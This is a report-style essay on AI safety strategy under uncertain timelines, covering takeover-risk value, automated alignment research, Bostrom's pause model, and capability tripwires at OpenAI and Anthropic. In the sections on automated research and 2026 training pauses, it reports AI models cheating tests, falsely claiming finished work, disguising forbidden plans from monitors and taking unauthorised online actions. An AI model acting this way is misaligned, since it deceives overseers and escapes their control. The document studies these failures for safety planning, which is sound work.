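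Toby Ord's hesitation about writing books shows how people can give too much weight to early arrival. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close, and after it came out he assumed there was no time for another. He now thinks he was too pessimistic, since on his forecast a five-year book project still keeps about 80% of its value.

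To make up for that 20% loss, a book would have to be 1.25 times as good as the best quick alternative. Few people work on AI safety now, which can make early work more valuable and matter more than the 20% loss. If direct work today is worth twice as much as the same work in five years, the book would have to be 2.5 times as good, or 3.75 times with tlevin's threefold advantage for early work.

Some projects that take years to pay off would still be worth choosing. Ord says a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that a best option that takes five to ten years to pay off will remain the best about half the time once the person allows for uncertain arrival dates.

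Plans for late arrival also have to suit a world that has changed by then. Ord recommends being more open to ideas that could not work today and less keen on ones tailored to current companies and officials. In Wiblin (2026), he gives the example of a European alternative to American AI projects. Starting one would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away, but it could be the most important project of all if transformative AI were ten years away.

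### What preventing a takeover is worth

How much good it does to prevent an AI takeover also depends on how well the future would otherwise go. MacAskill and Taylor therefore multiply the reduction in takeover risk by the value of a future without a takeover. An appendix to their note, which also appeared online as *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, estimates that value by multiplying four probabilities. These are Taylor's estimates for three dates at which AI might become able to do all AI research:

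| If there is no AI takeover, the chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or a pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Power going to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| Their reflection and joint decisions turning out well | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| All four together | 21% | 27% | 16% |

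The note gives 14% for the last figure, but the four probabilities multiply to 16%. MacAskill is much more pessimistic, with about 4% for 2027, 7% for 2035 and 4% for 2045, but his estimates also peak in 2035. Preventing a takeover is therefore worth 29% more in 2035 than in 2027 on Taylor's numbers, and 54% more on MacAskill's. Someone would have more leverage in 2027 if they could reduce the risk by more than 29% or 54% as much again as they could in 2035. If arrival in 2035 were also twice as likely, they would have to reduce the risk 2.6 to 3.1 times as much in 2027 as in 2035 to justify focusing on 2027.

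They think it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once have more leverage if transformative AI arrives in 2027. They think funders probably don't, because new organisations would have too little time to hire people and use the money well, and they advise funders who want to prevent a takeover to focus on arrival dates closer to 2035.

MacAskill and Taylor tentatively favour aiming at arrival in 2045 for work that would improve a future without an AI takeover, such as preventing people from using AI to stage coups. This work matters only if humanity avoids a takeover, which they think is more likely if AI arrives later. Greenblatt finds this the most persuasive argument against his position, but he doubts that a large share of effort should go to such work, or that it has more leverage if AI arrives late.

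MacAskill and Taylor present these as rough results, and Taylor calls several of her numbers "illegible guesses". The low value for 2045 comes mainly from their expectation that authoritarian governments, especially China's, would have more influence by then. Anyone who doubts that has less reason to trust the drop after 2035.

### The order in which changes arrive

A plan for early arrival is easiest to design if the world still looks much as it does today. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) questions that assumption. Lizka Vaintrob, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Oliver Sourbut argue that less advanced AI may already have changed the economy, politics or the way people make decisions before AGI arrives. They therefore think that learning which changes will come first would guide action at least as much as better estimates of the date. They describe three possible paths:

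- **A silent intelligence explosion.** AI changes little until a breakthrough sets off very rapid improvement. Institutions are still much like today's, so the priorities are preparing to automate safety research and perhaps a coordinated slowdown.
- **A turbocharged economy.** AI speeds up growth and research across many industries while large numbers of people lose their jobs. Governments may struggle to keep up, and different groups may hold power by the time AGI arrives. Useful preparation includes legal and technical rules for AI agents of roughly human ability.
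- **Epistemics first.** AI changes how people find information and coordinate before it can act independently on large tasks. Ambitious international cooperation could become feasible, so it is worth planning for now. People also need ways to tell which AI systems are trustworthy, because bad ones could mislead millions.

In a post introducing the article, Lizka warned that most preparation could be nearly worthless if it assumes that AGI will arrive in a world otherwise like today's. The three researchers accept that specialists might have unusual influence on the silent path, because few others would be paying attention, but they doubt that specialists are well placed to help in practice. Technology rarely advances in large jumps, and the researchers think today's AI is already close to being able to cause major changes.

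They also think people may be able to influence the order in which changes arrive. For example, a funder could speed up the development of tools that help people coordinate, so that these are in use before the most dangerous systems exist. Work on the first changes also has an advantage in leverage, because those changes are easier to predict and nobody can go back to fix them later.

Readers of Ord's essay on LessWrong disagreed about how many years could separate the changes AI brings. One found it plausible that AI would leave half of all people unemployable, and double technological progress, years before it could take over the world. Another replied that by then AI would be doing the conceptual part of AI research more than 100 times as fast as people do now. This reader thought that ten years' worth of human research and a month of training would then be enough to produce vastly superhuman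 AI.

On those figures, the gap would be about ten weeks, far too short for most preparation. A third reader expected progress to stall until better chips became available, which would leave more time. Forethought's advice about the order of changes is most useful if the first or third reader is right.

### One person and a whole field

Estimates of average leverage can mislead an individual. An experienced researcher may be able to help a developer next month, while a first-year student can do little about AI that arrives in 2027, however important that year may be. One LessWrong reader found Ord's essay heartening for people who are too young or have too little money to contribute soon. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord says that people who can achieve something now should keep doing it, but someone with a rare chance to build an institution or gain influence over a decade shouldn't give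 it up because AI might arrive first.

A field also has to consider how many people make the same choice. In the example with scores of 1 and 0.8, every researcher who used those numbers would choose early arrival and nobody would work on late arrival, although the best split would be close to even. Ord therefore thinks funders, career advisers and movement builders should watch over the whole portfolio. An individual who knows nothing about what others are doing can't tell when a date already has enough people working on it.

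MacAskill and Taylor report that the effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25% a year. If that continued, it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027, which gives funders a reason to build up people and organisations for later arrival dates. But the work of a researcher who doesn't train or recruit anyone may matter more now, because more colleagues would be able to do the same work in 2035.

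### Preparations that are useful at any date

Work aimed at one arrival date can also help if AI arrives at another, and Greenblatt thinks work on early arrival carries over better. This can change which date to aim for. With the same 20% chance of early arrival, but leverage only three times as high as in the late case, early arrival scores 0.6 and late arrival 0.8. If work on early arrival would keep half its value in the late case, and work on late arrival would keep a fifth of its value in the early case, the totals become 1.0 for early arrival and 0.92 for late arrival, making early arrival the better choice.

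Some work aimed at early arrival would do harm if AI came late. One LessWrong reader objected that Anthropic and other developers use the possibility of early arrival to justify joining the leaders in AI development, and then push that development forward. Ord worries that safety advocates will compromise their principles to please companies or officials who are influential now but may not be by 2035.

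A few preparations depend much less on the date. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recalls that when "short timelines" still meant 10 to 20 years, people were urging more safety research, an international consensus on which AI systems are too dangerous to build, and better security at the leading developers. All three would be useful if transformative AI arrived in 2028 and could still be useful in 2045, though the research and security would need updating. Trained people are also useful at most arrival dates, once they are ready. MacAskill and Taylor point out that a research community formed to deal with early arrival could turn to other problems if AI came later.

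The value of other preparations depends heavily on when AI arrives. Detailed plans based on today's safety techniques are most valuable if it arrives soon. MacAskill and Taylor think late arrival favours outreach to students, support for politicians in junior offices and the development of AI safety research in China. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* recommends that people prepare for AGI that might arrive in 20 or 50 years as well as in the next ten. Some preparation for late arrival has to begin now, since a junior politician may need a decade to reach an influential office.

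## Which work can be left until AI systems can help with it?

Some questions about AI will need an answer eventually, but not yet. If AI systems can soon do research faster and more cheaply than people, spending a year of human labour on such a question today is a poor use of time. Ord's 2014 point about nearsightedness was that later researchers would be better informed. This argument for deferral goes further, because the later researchers would also be far more numerous.

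### What can't wait

A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum applies the argument to AI strategy, the study of what people should do about advanced AI. The field already has more open questions than researchers. Once AI multiplies research capacity, earlier human work on questions that could have waited may prove to have been worth orders of magnitude less than it seemed. The writers put the turning point a month or two after capacity reaches 100 times today's level. They guess that this is about five years away, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 15 years.

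On their reasoning, a question deserves attention now if it meets at least one of these tests:

- Somebody must make a decision that depends on the answer before the AI help arrives.
- An early choice would be hard to reverse, or would strongly affect how well placed people are later.
- The answer would bring the AI help forward or make it better, for example by keeping early systems from burying researchers in plausible rubbish.
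- The question calls for new concepts, which AI may be slow to devise even when it is good at research within existing ones.

They would assume that work on a later stage can wait unless there is a specific reason to start it now. They would start on rules for managing today's weaker AI agents, but postpone designing a legal system for living alongside superintelligent ones and deciding how to divide up galaxies. They often recommend a small first attempt even at work they would postpone, in case they have misjudged what can wait.

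Several commenters defended early work. One pointed out that strategy research is almost pure thought, whereas monitoring for biological threats or building a coalition involves delays that extra thinking can't remove. Most of the work on institutions, security and law discussed earlier in this report involves such delays, so the argument for waiting applies to only part of preparation. Another commenter noted that people who have tried to answer a question know better what a good answer looks like, and so how to automate the work.

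The most useful objection concerned the probability that help will come. Suppose a question has a 50% chance of later receiving more than 100 times as much work, and otherwise will receive no appreciable extra work. The expected value of working on it now is then about half what it would be if no help were coming. At a 90% chance of help, it falls to about a tenth. The best project of one type is often more than twice as good as the best of another, so a 50% chance of help shouldn't rule a question out.

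The commenter who made this calculation doubted that many questions deserve a probability above 90%, because outsiders may not have access to the best systems, people may need an answer early enough to persuade others, and AI may master engineering well before philosophy. One of the writers accepted the mathematics but was more confident about some questions. For example, someone living before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that people would have far more capacity to think about space strategy by the time anyone reached the Moon.

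### A year of work now or a burst later

A funder's choice is slightly different, because money saved now can pay for the work later. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid human researchers $150 an hour and put the cost of running an AI agent at about $4 an hour. At those rates, $300,000 would buy either a 2,000-hour year of human work or 75,000 agent-hours, which is about 450 agents running day and night for a week.

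Suppose for now that an agent's hour is worth as much as a person's, so the burst equals 37.5 years of human work. Returns diminish, so let *n* years of work be worth log₂(1+*n*). Then one human year is worth 1 and the burst is worth 5.3.

The burst may not happen in time, or its results may be wrong. If there is an 80% chance that it happens in time, and a 75% chance that its results are then sound, the funder has a 60% chance of getting a useful answer. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 5.3, or about 3.2 times as much as paying for the human year now. Even if an agent's hour were worth only a tenth of a person's, waiting would be worth about 1.3 times as much.

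But this assumes that a wrong answer does no harm. There is a 20% chance that the burst happens and misleads the funder, and acting on a false assurance of safety could be disastrous. If the harm from being misled were more than about 11 times the benefit of the human year, the funder should pay for the human year instead, assuming it carries no similar danger.

Preparing for the burst can be worth more than either option alone. Suppose the funder spends $30,000 now on ways to check the results, which raises the chance that the results are sound from 75% to 90%. The value of waiting then rises from 3.2 to 3.7, even though less money is left for the burst. The chance of being misled also falls from 20% to 8%.

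### What automated researchers have achieved

The study by Chen and colleagues, published by Anthropic in August 2026, is evidence that such a burst could work on some problems. It covers ten alignment failures, or ways an AI system behaves against its makers' intentions, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and complying with disguised harmful requests.

For each failure, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. The score combined three to five public tests and fell to zero if the model failed to improve on any of them. A method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified.

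On all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's result on a test the agents never saw. The gains carried over to larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. However, each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. Picking the highest of that many noisy scores also exaggerates its quality. The agents had little to beat on three of the seven failures, where no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact.

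Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest having people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

Deferral would eventually require AI to help make a more capable successor safe. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data to fix ten failures in an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The model trained on this data scored 65% on an automated audit of those failures, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the audit did not measure any other failures.

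Results are less encouraging for open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents unpublished research questions. The agents did the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results. These were only two case studies, but they suggest that AI may make the engineering easy before anyone can rely on its scientific judgment.

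### Errors that nobody notices

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why this gap could be dangerous. They focus on tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people are systematically bad at judging, such as deciding what a laboratory test of honesty implies about a powerful system in the real world. They argue that research agents could produce a convincing but false case that the next system is safe, even without intending to deceive anyone.

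People make such mistakes too, but an agent's mistakes may be harder to spot. Training rewards agents for work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make errors that no human would make, or rely on arguments that no human can follow. In other sciences, later experiments usually expose a mistake, but here a developer might release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

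Combining many studies doesn't necessarily help. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about six in a million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is at least 10%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to have more of these shared weaknesses, because copies of one model share the same training.

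Current AI systems already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' findings that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. In the Anthropic study, monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. Most of these agents had only resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance, but eight had tried to disguise a forbidden plan. Agents that tried harder to avoid detection might have succeeded more often.

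### What has to be ready first

The Anthropic study was possible because people had already built public tests for all ten failures. Postponing the research therefore means working on tests early. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents the notes and code from finished projects they could not have seen in training, then comparing the agents' conclusions with the known results. They would also have one team hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, helped by AI, try to find them.

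Computing power may be scarce just when the burst should happen, since developers will want the same chips to improve their systems. The 1,601 methods in the Anthropic study needed at most about 800 chip-hours of training, which is cheap. But Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only when an AI system works for days at a time, so each experiment would take much longer. A funder or government that plans to rely on AI researchers could negotiate access to chips and models in advance, since the money it has saved may not buy much otherwise.

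Somebody also has to decide what the agents should work on. In one part of the Anthropic study, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own approach, but people had already chosen the problem and the measure of success. If funders and developers disagree about these choices when the burst begins, they could spend much of it arguing.

Finally, people need the answers in time to use them. A week of AI research could produce an excellent draft law, but passing it could still take years. Whether work can be deferred therefore depends on the latest date at which an answer would still be useful, which may be long before transformative AI arrives.

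### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies similar reasoning to the release of superintelligence itself and asks how long people alive today should want to wait. Much of the safety work may be easier once the system exists, provided that its makers pause to do it.

His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400 years by ending ageing. If the only choice is between launching now and never, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

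Waiting can make a launch safer, but people die in the meantime. Let *p₀* be the risk today and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m₀* = 1/40 before launch and *m₁* = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The best delay is:

t* = (1/r)·ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the formula gives a negative number, the best delay is zero. The table applies it to three levels of initial risk.

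| Yearly fall in risk | Delay if risk starts at 20% | Delay if risk starts at 50% | Delay if risk starts at 80% | Launch once risk falls to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 5% | None | 8.8 years | 18.0 years | 32% |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 9.4 years | 10% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

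Waiting is worthwhile for longest when risk falls at an intermediate rate. If risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the first year of waiting removes half a percentage point of risk, but 2.5% of people die that year, and the loss in chances to benefit is more than twice as large. If risk falls by 90% a year, it is down to 5% after one year and 0.5% after two, so there is soon little left to gain by waiting. At 10% a year, waiting is worthwhile at first, and it takes more than nine years for the yearly gain to shrink to the yearly loss.

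Discounting future years of life by 3% a year lengthens the 9.4-year delay to 11.3 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life today, the delay shortens to 6.7 years.

Bostrom then lets the rate of safety progress change over time. Before the system exists, researchers can study only its predecessors, so he assumes moderate progress. Once it exists, he expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several slower years and then very little. In most of his scenarios, the best pause after the system is built lasts from a few months to a few years. It can also be worth building the system sooner and then pausing, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

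The burst of safety progress is an assumption, and nobody can measure it yet. The Anthropic results make such a burst more plausible for failures that people can easily test for. If the errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe are common, a few months of AI help could increase people's confidence more than it increases safety.

Bostrom also lists many ways in which a pause could backfire. He shares Carl Shulman's concern that acting too early could spoil the chance of a later pause. Development could move to less careful countries, or better chips and algorithms could accumulate and cause a sudden jump in capabilities when the pause ends. A leading developer that paused only until its competitors caught up would avoid many of these problems, but he thinks current leads are only a few months.

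### Whose interests count

The model takes a person-affecting view, which here means that it counts only the interests of people who already exist. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that this leaves out future generations, whom Bostrom's earlier work helped make central to the study of existential risk. He also thinks that most people would reject a substantial risk of extinction in exchange for a very long life, and that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk, but Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent.

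Another critic points to a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to mean the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the simplest model implies that it would be acceptable to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise slightly. Most people would find that conclusion monstrous.

Häggström suspects that Bostrom can disown the conclusions whenever someone challenges them by saying he was only working out what one view implies. Bostrom said in an online discussion that he wouldn't argue that this view is correct, and he thought it plausible that people would quote the paper carelessly. In a foreword to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. He replied to another critic that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who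 may live thousands of years from now. That may be true, but it doesn't show that societies ought to decide this way.

Bostrom's preference for short pauses and a fast approach depends heavily on counting only people alive today. Suppose instead that the aim is only to keep humanity from extinction, and that waiting carries an assumed 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, a rough calculation shows the best delay rising from 9.4 years to about 38, and the risk at launch falling from 19% to just under 1%. His advice to save some of the delay for when the real system exists depends much less on whom we count, since a month of rapid safety progress is valuable on either view.

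## Can warning signs replace dates as the signal to act?

People who disagree about when transformative AI will arrive can still agree on what to do if something specific happens first. A trigger is an observable event or test result that an organisation has agreed in advance will start a specified action.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gave an early description of if-then commitments for AI in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In such a commitment, a developer agrees that if an AI model has capability X, it will delay training or release until safeguards Y are in place. Karnofsky's main example of X is the ability to guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The developer could release such a model only if determined users reliably failed to get that help from it, and could store it only where terrorists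 would be very unlikely to steal it.

People can support the commitment whether they expect this capability next year or decades from now. If the capability arrives soon, the commitment will soon produce safeguards, and until the capability arrives, the commitment requires little more than regular testing.

Karnofsky calls a capability that should trigger action a tripwire. Tests can rarely show exactly when a model reaches it, so he suggests leaving a buffer by acting when the capability looks near. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six capabilities that might serve as tripwires.

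Forecasts still matter under his scheme. He suggests that a developer estimate how many years away the tripwire is and staff its teams so that the safeguards are ready by then. The developer would therefore need an estimated date to decide when to start work, even though the tripwire determines when the work must be finished.

### Thresholds at the developers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

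In cybersecurity, a model rated High removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. One rated Critical could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI first treated a launch as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, as a precaution. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model had passed OpenAI's "canary thresholds" on three tests, which covered hacking puzzles, flaws in real web applications and operations in a simulated network. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary but not sufficient for High. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but applied the safeguards because it could no longer rule this out.

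The other leading developers had similar schemes when Karnofsky wrote. Anthropic tied stricter security and misuse controls to rising levels of capability, while Google DeepMind decided case by case which safeguards each level needed. Anthropic now also publishes safety goals with target dates in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

### When a warning is early enough

A trigger is sufficient on its own only if people can finish the response between noticing the warning and meeting the danger. Let W be the interval between warning and danger, D the delay in detecting the warning, and L the lead time of the response. The condition is:

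L ≤ W − D

OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model on 1 September 2026, 208 days, or about seven months, after the first High launch (*Path to Astra*, 2026). But a Critical model needs protection while it is still in development, and OpenAI had concluded by 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). W is 183 days, or about six months, when measured from the first High launch to 7 August.

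The detection delay for the High level is unknown. For Astra, OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding. If the delay was also about a month for the High level, the response had to take no more than five months.

The table shows the latest date work could have started and still been ready by 7 August. The last three rows use the rough lead times from the start of this report.

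| Preparation | Time needed | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| Securing the research environment for the largest training run | About six weeks | Late June 2026 |
| Automated search for ways around an AI model's safeguards | 7.5 months | Late December 2025 |
| A large security project | Two years | August 2024 |
| A law | Three years | August 2023 |
| Training a researcher | Five years | August 2021 |

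Only the first of these could have waited for the warning in February. The six weeks is roughly how long OpenAI took to restart its largest run after it disclosed a serious incident in July. Monitoring and restrictions on who may use a model are similarly quick to put in place. OpenAI also had time to improve its models' refusals. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other protections would still need to stop the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

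The second row is a project at Anthropic. On 19 February 2026 the company set a goal of finding weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. It finished on 6 October, almost three months ahead of its original target of 1 January 2027. The work took about seven and a half months, but the target allowed more than ten, so a planner who trusted that estimate would have wanted to start even earlier. The project is unrelated to OpenAI's cyber levels, but it gives a measured lead time for a substantial safeguard.

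Some of OpenAI's protections also predate the February warning. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, GPT-5.3-Codex launched with training to refuse clearly malicious requests and with monitors that sent high-risk traffic to a less capable model. Staff must have built these before launch. They had some notice, because the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* had said in November 2025 that models would probably cross the High threshold soon. Changes to a model's initial training have to start even earlier, and OpenAI says such changes contributed to Astra's better behaviour.

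### How far ahead the trigger must be

The seven months between High and Critical may not be typical. The interval can also be estimated from how fast AI capabilities grow. METR measures the length of tasks that an AI system completes 50% of the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, though a correction in March lowered some recent values. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimates a slower doubling time of about four months, using tasks that systems complete 80% of the time.

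If task length doubles every T days, the warning must come (L + D)/T doublings before the danger. The table assumes a 30-day detection delay and shows how many times longer the dangerous system's tasks would be than those of the system that sets off the trigger.

| Lead time of the response | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.6 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 5.3 times | 3.4 times |
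| 2 years | 370 times | 75 times |
| 3 years | 6,400 times | 600 times |

If the danger begins when AI can do a month of skilled work, or about 160 hours, a two-year security project would have to start when AI can do 26 minutes of work on the faster trend, or just over two hours on the slower one. METR's table lists GPT-5, released in August 2025, at more than three and a half hours. That exceeds both thresholds, so for anyone who needs two years to prepare for that danger, the time to start has already passed.

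A trigger defined by capability also gives less warning when progress speeds up. Over METR's whole series since 2019, the doubling time was about 196 days, so a trigger set two doublings before the danger would have given about 13 months' notice. With a doubling time of 89 days, the same trigger gives less than six months.

OpenAI doesn't define its levels by task length, so the task-length trends don't predict when models will reach the next level. For comparison, in the 208 days between High and Critical, task length would double 2.3 times on the faster trend and 1.7 times on the slower one.

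### Tests that run out of range

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A response that takes six months would have to start at about 30 hours on the faster trend, or 48 on the slower one, to be finished before the 160-hour danger arrives. METR can't yet measure either level reliably, so the planner would have to start at 16 hours, earlier than necessary, or fund longer tests.

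Cyber tests have the same problem. Astra scored 100% on a public test of its ability to exploit known flaws, so that test can't detect further improvement. OpenAI also worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. If a model has already seen the answers, its score can set off a trigger too early.

Tests can also miss some of a model's capabilities. Karnofsky notes that different prompts, extra training or better tools may reveal abilities that a test did not. A model may also refuse to answer. To avoid underestimating its models, OpenAI counts refusals on biology tests as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

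Infrequent testing also adds to the delay. OpenAI's models scored 27% on one set of hacking puzzles in August 2025 and 76% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. If OpenAI had set a trigger at 50% and tested only those two models, it could have learned up to three months late that the trigger had been reached.

Small differences in test results can affect when a warning comes. OpenAI did not classify GPT-5.2-Codex as High because its results were not consistent enough. On the web application test, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran only 34 challenges, so the gap is about one challenge. OpenAI also considered other evidence, but it would be a mistake to treat 5 February as the exact date AI became more dangerous.

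### False alarms

A precautionary threshold shortens the detection delay because planners don't have to wait for proof, but it also produces more false alarms. How many are acceptable depends on how much the response costs compared with the harm it would prevent. If it costs a twentieth as much, a planner should act on a 5% chance of danger, even though 19 in 20 alarms at that level would be false. If it costs half as much, the chance should be at least 50%.

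It therefore makes sense to give reversible measures that take few resources a sensitive trigger, and those that take many a stricter one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which automated monitors alert staff to a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring itself uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

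Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. If this happens often, customers will press OpenAI to make the triggers less sensitive.

### Disputed readings

Even a published rating can be ambiguous. When GPT-5.3-Codex launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the company's first model that "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026). The system card published the same day was more cautious.

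The problem is harder when competing companies have to agree on one measure. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a short piece of text). Lower perplexity means better prediction. Altman backed the idea, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

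OpenAI measured a log perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on a fixed sample of its own code. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that this range is an extrapolation, not the proposed limit, which nobody has set yet.

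In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, but the second divides it into 30% more tokens. If the first has a log-perplexity of 0.91 per token, the second has 0.70. A shared limit between these values would stop one developer but not the other, even though their models predict equally well. Measuring perplexity per word or per character would remove this distortion, but developers would still have to agree on which text to use.

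Perplexity also misses improvements made after a model's initial training. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart. A trigger based on perplexity alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress between them. Mowshowitz still thinks the measure is useful, and Pachocki wants to combine it with other measures.

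### Thresholds rewritten under pressure

A developer that writes its own thresholds can change them when they become burdensome. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise its framework, 11 days after it found that Astra might be Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) connects the revision to Astra's approach to the threshold. The changes OpenAI described were mostly stricter, including more monitoring and stronger isolation. But two weeks later OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough to release Astra, and no outsider had comparable authority to challenge that judgment. In February, Anthropic had already dropped a pledge to pause (discussed in a later section).

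Karnofsky expected the early commitments to be rewritten for a better reason too. He called them experiments and thought that many of their tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived within a year or two. He also suggested an escape clause for a developer whose less careful competitor is about to build a more capable model. Such a clause makes a commitment easier to adopt but weakens it in a close race.

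*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that standards have slipped even though no one changed a written commitment. A sensible commitment made in 2020 might have called for a pause if AI appeared deceptive or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things, or come close, and development has continued. The argument depends on choosing the triggers in hindsight, and early examples of deception may be less dangerous than people would have guessed in 2020. But the argument is still a good reason to write down the planned response along with the warning sign, because people get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them.

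### What stopped training in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training between July and September. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they did so after AI agents in testing environments took unauthorised actions online.

| When | Developer | What stopped | What prompted it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Mainly the incident | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run |
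| 7 August | OpenAI | Work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls | The Critical threshold | Until each activity met the controls |
| Reported 1 September | Anthropic | Some reinforcement learning | Incidents | Temporary |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | An incident | 11 days |

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, was the main activity affected. Only the 7 August stop clearly followed a planned threshold. OpenAI cites both the July incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for its slower pace that month, so their effects are hard to separate completely. According to Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, Anthropic had previously said it would not need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed.

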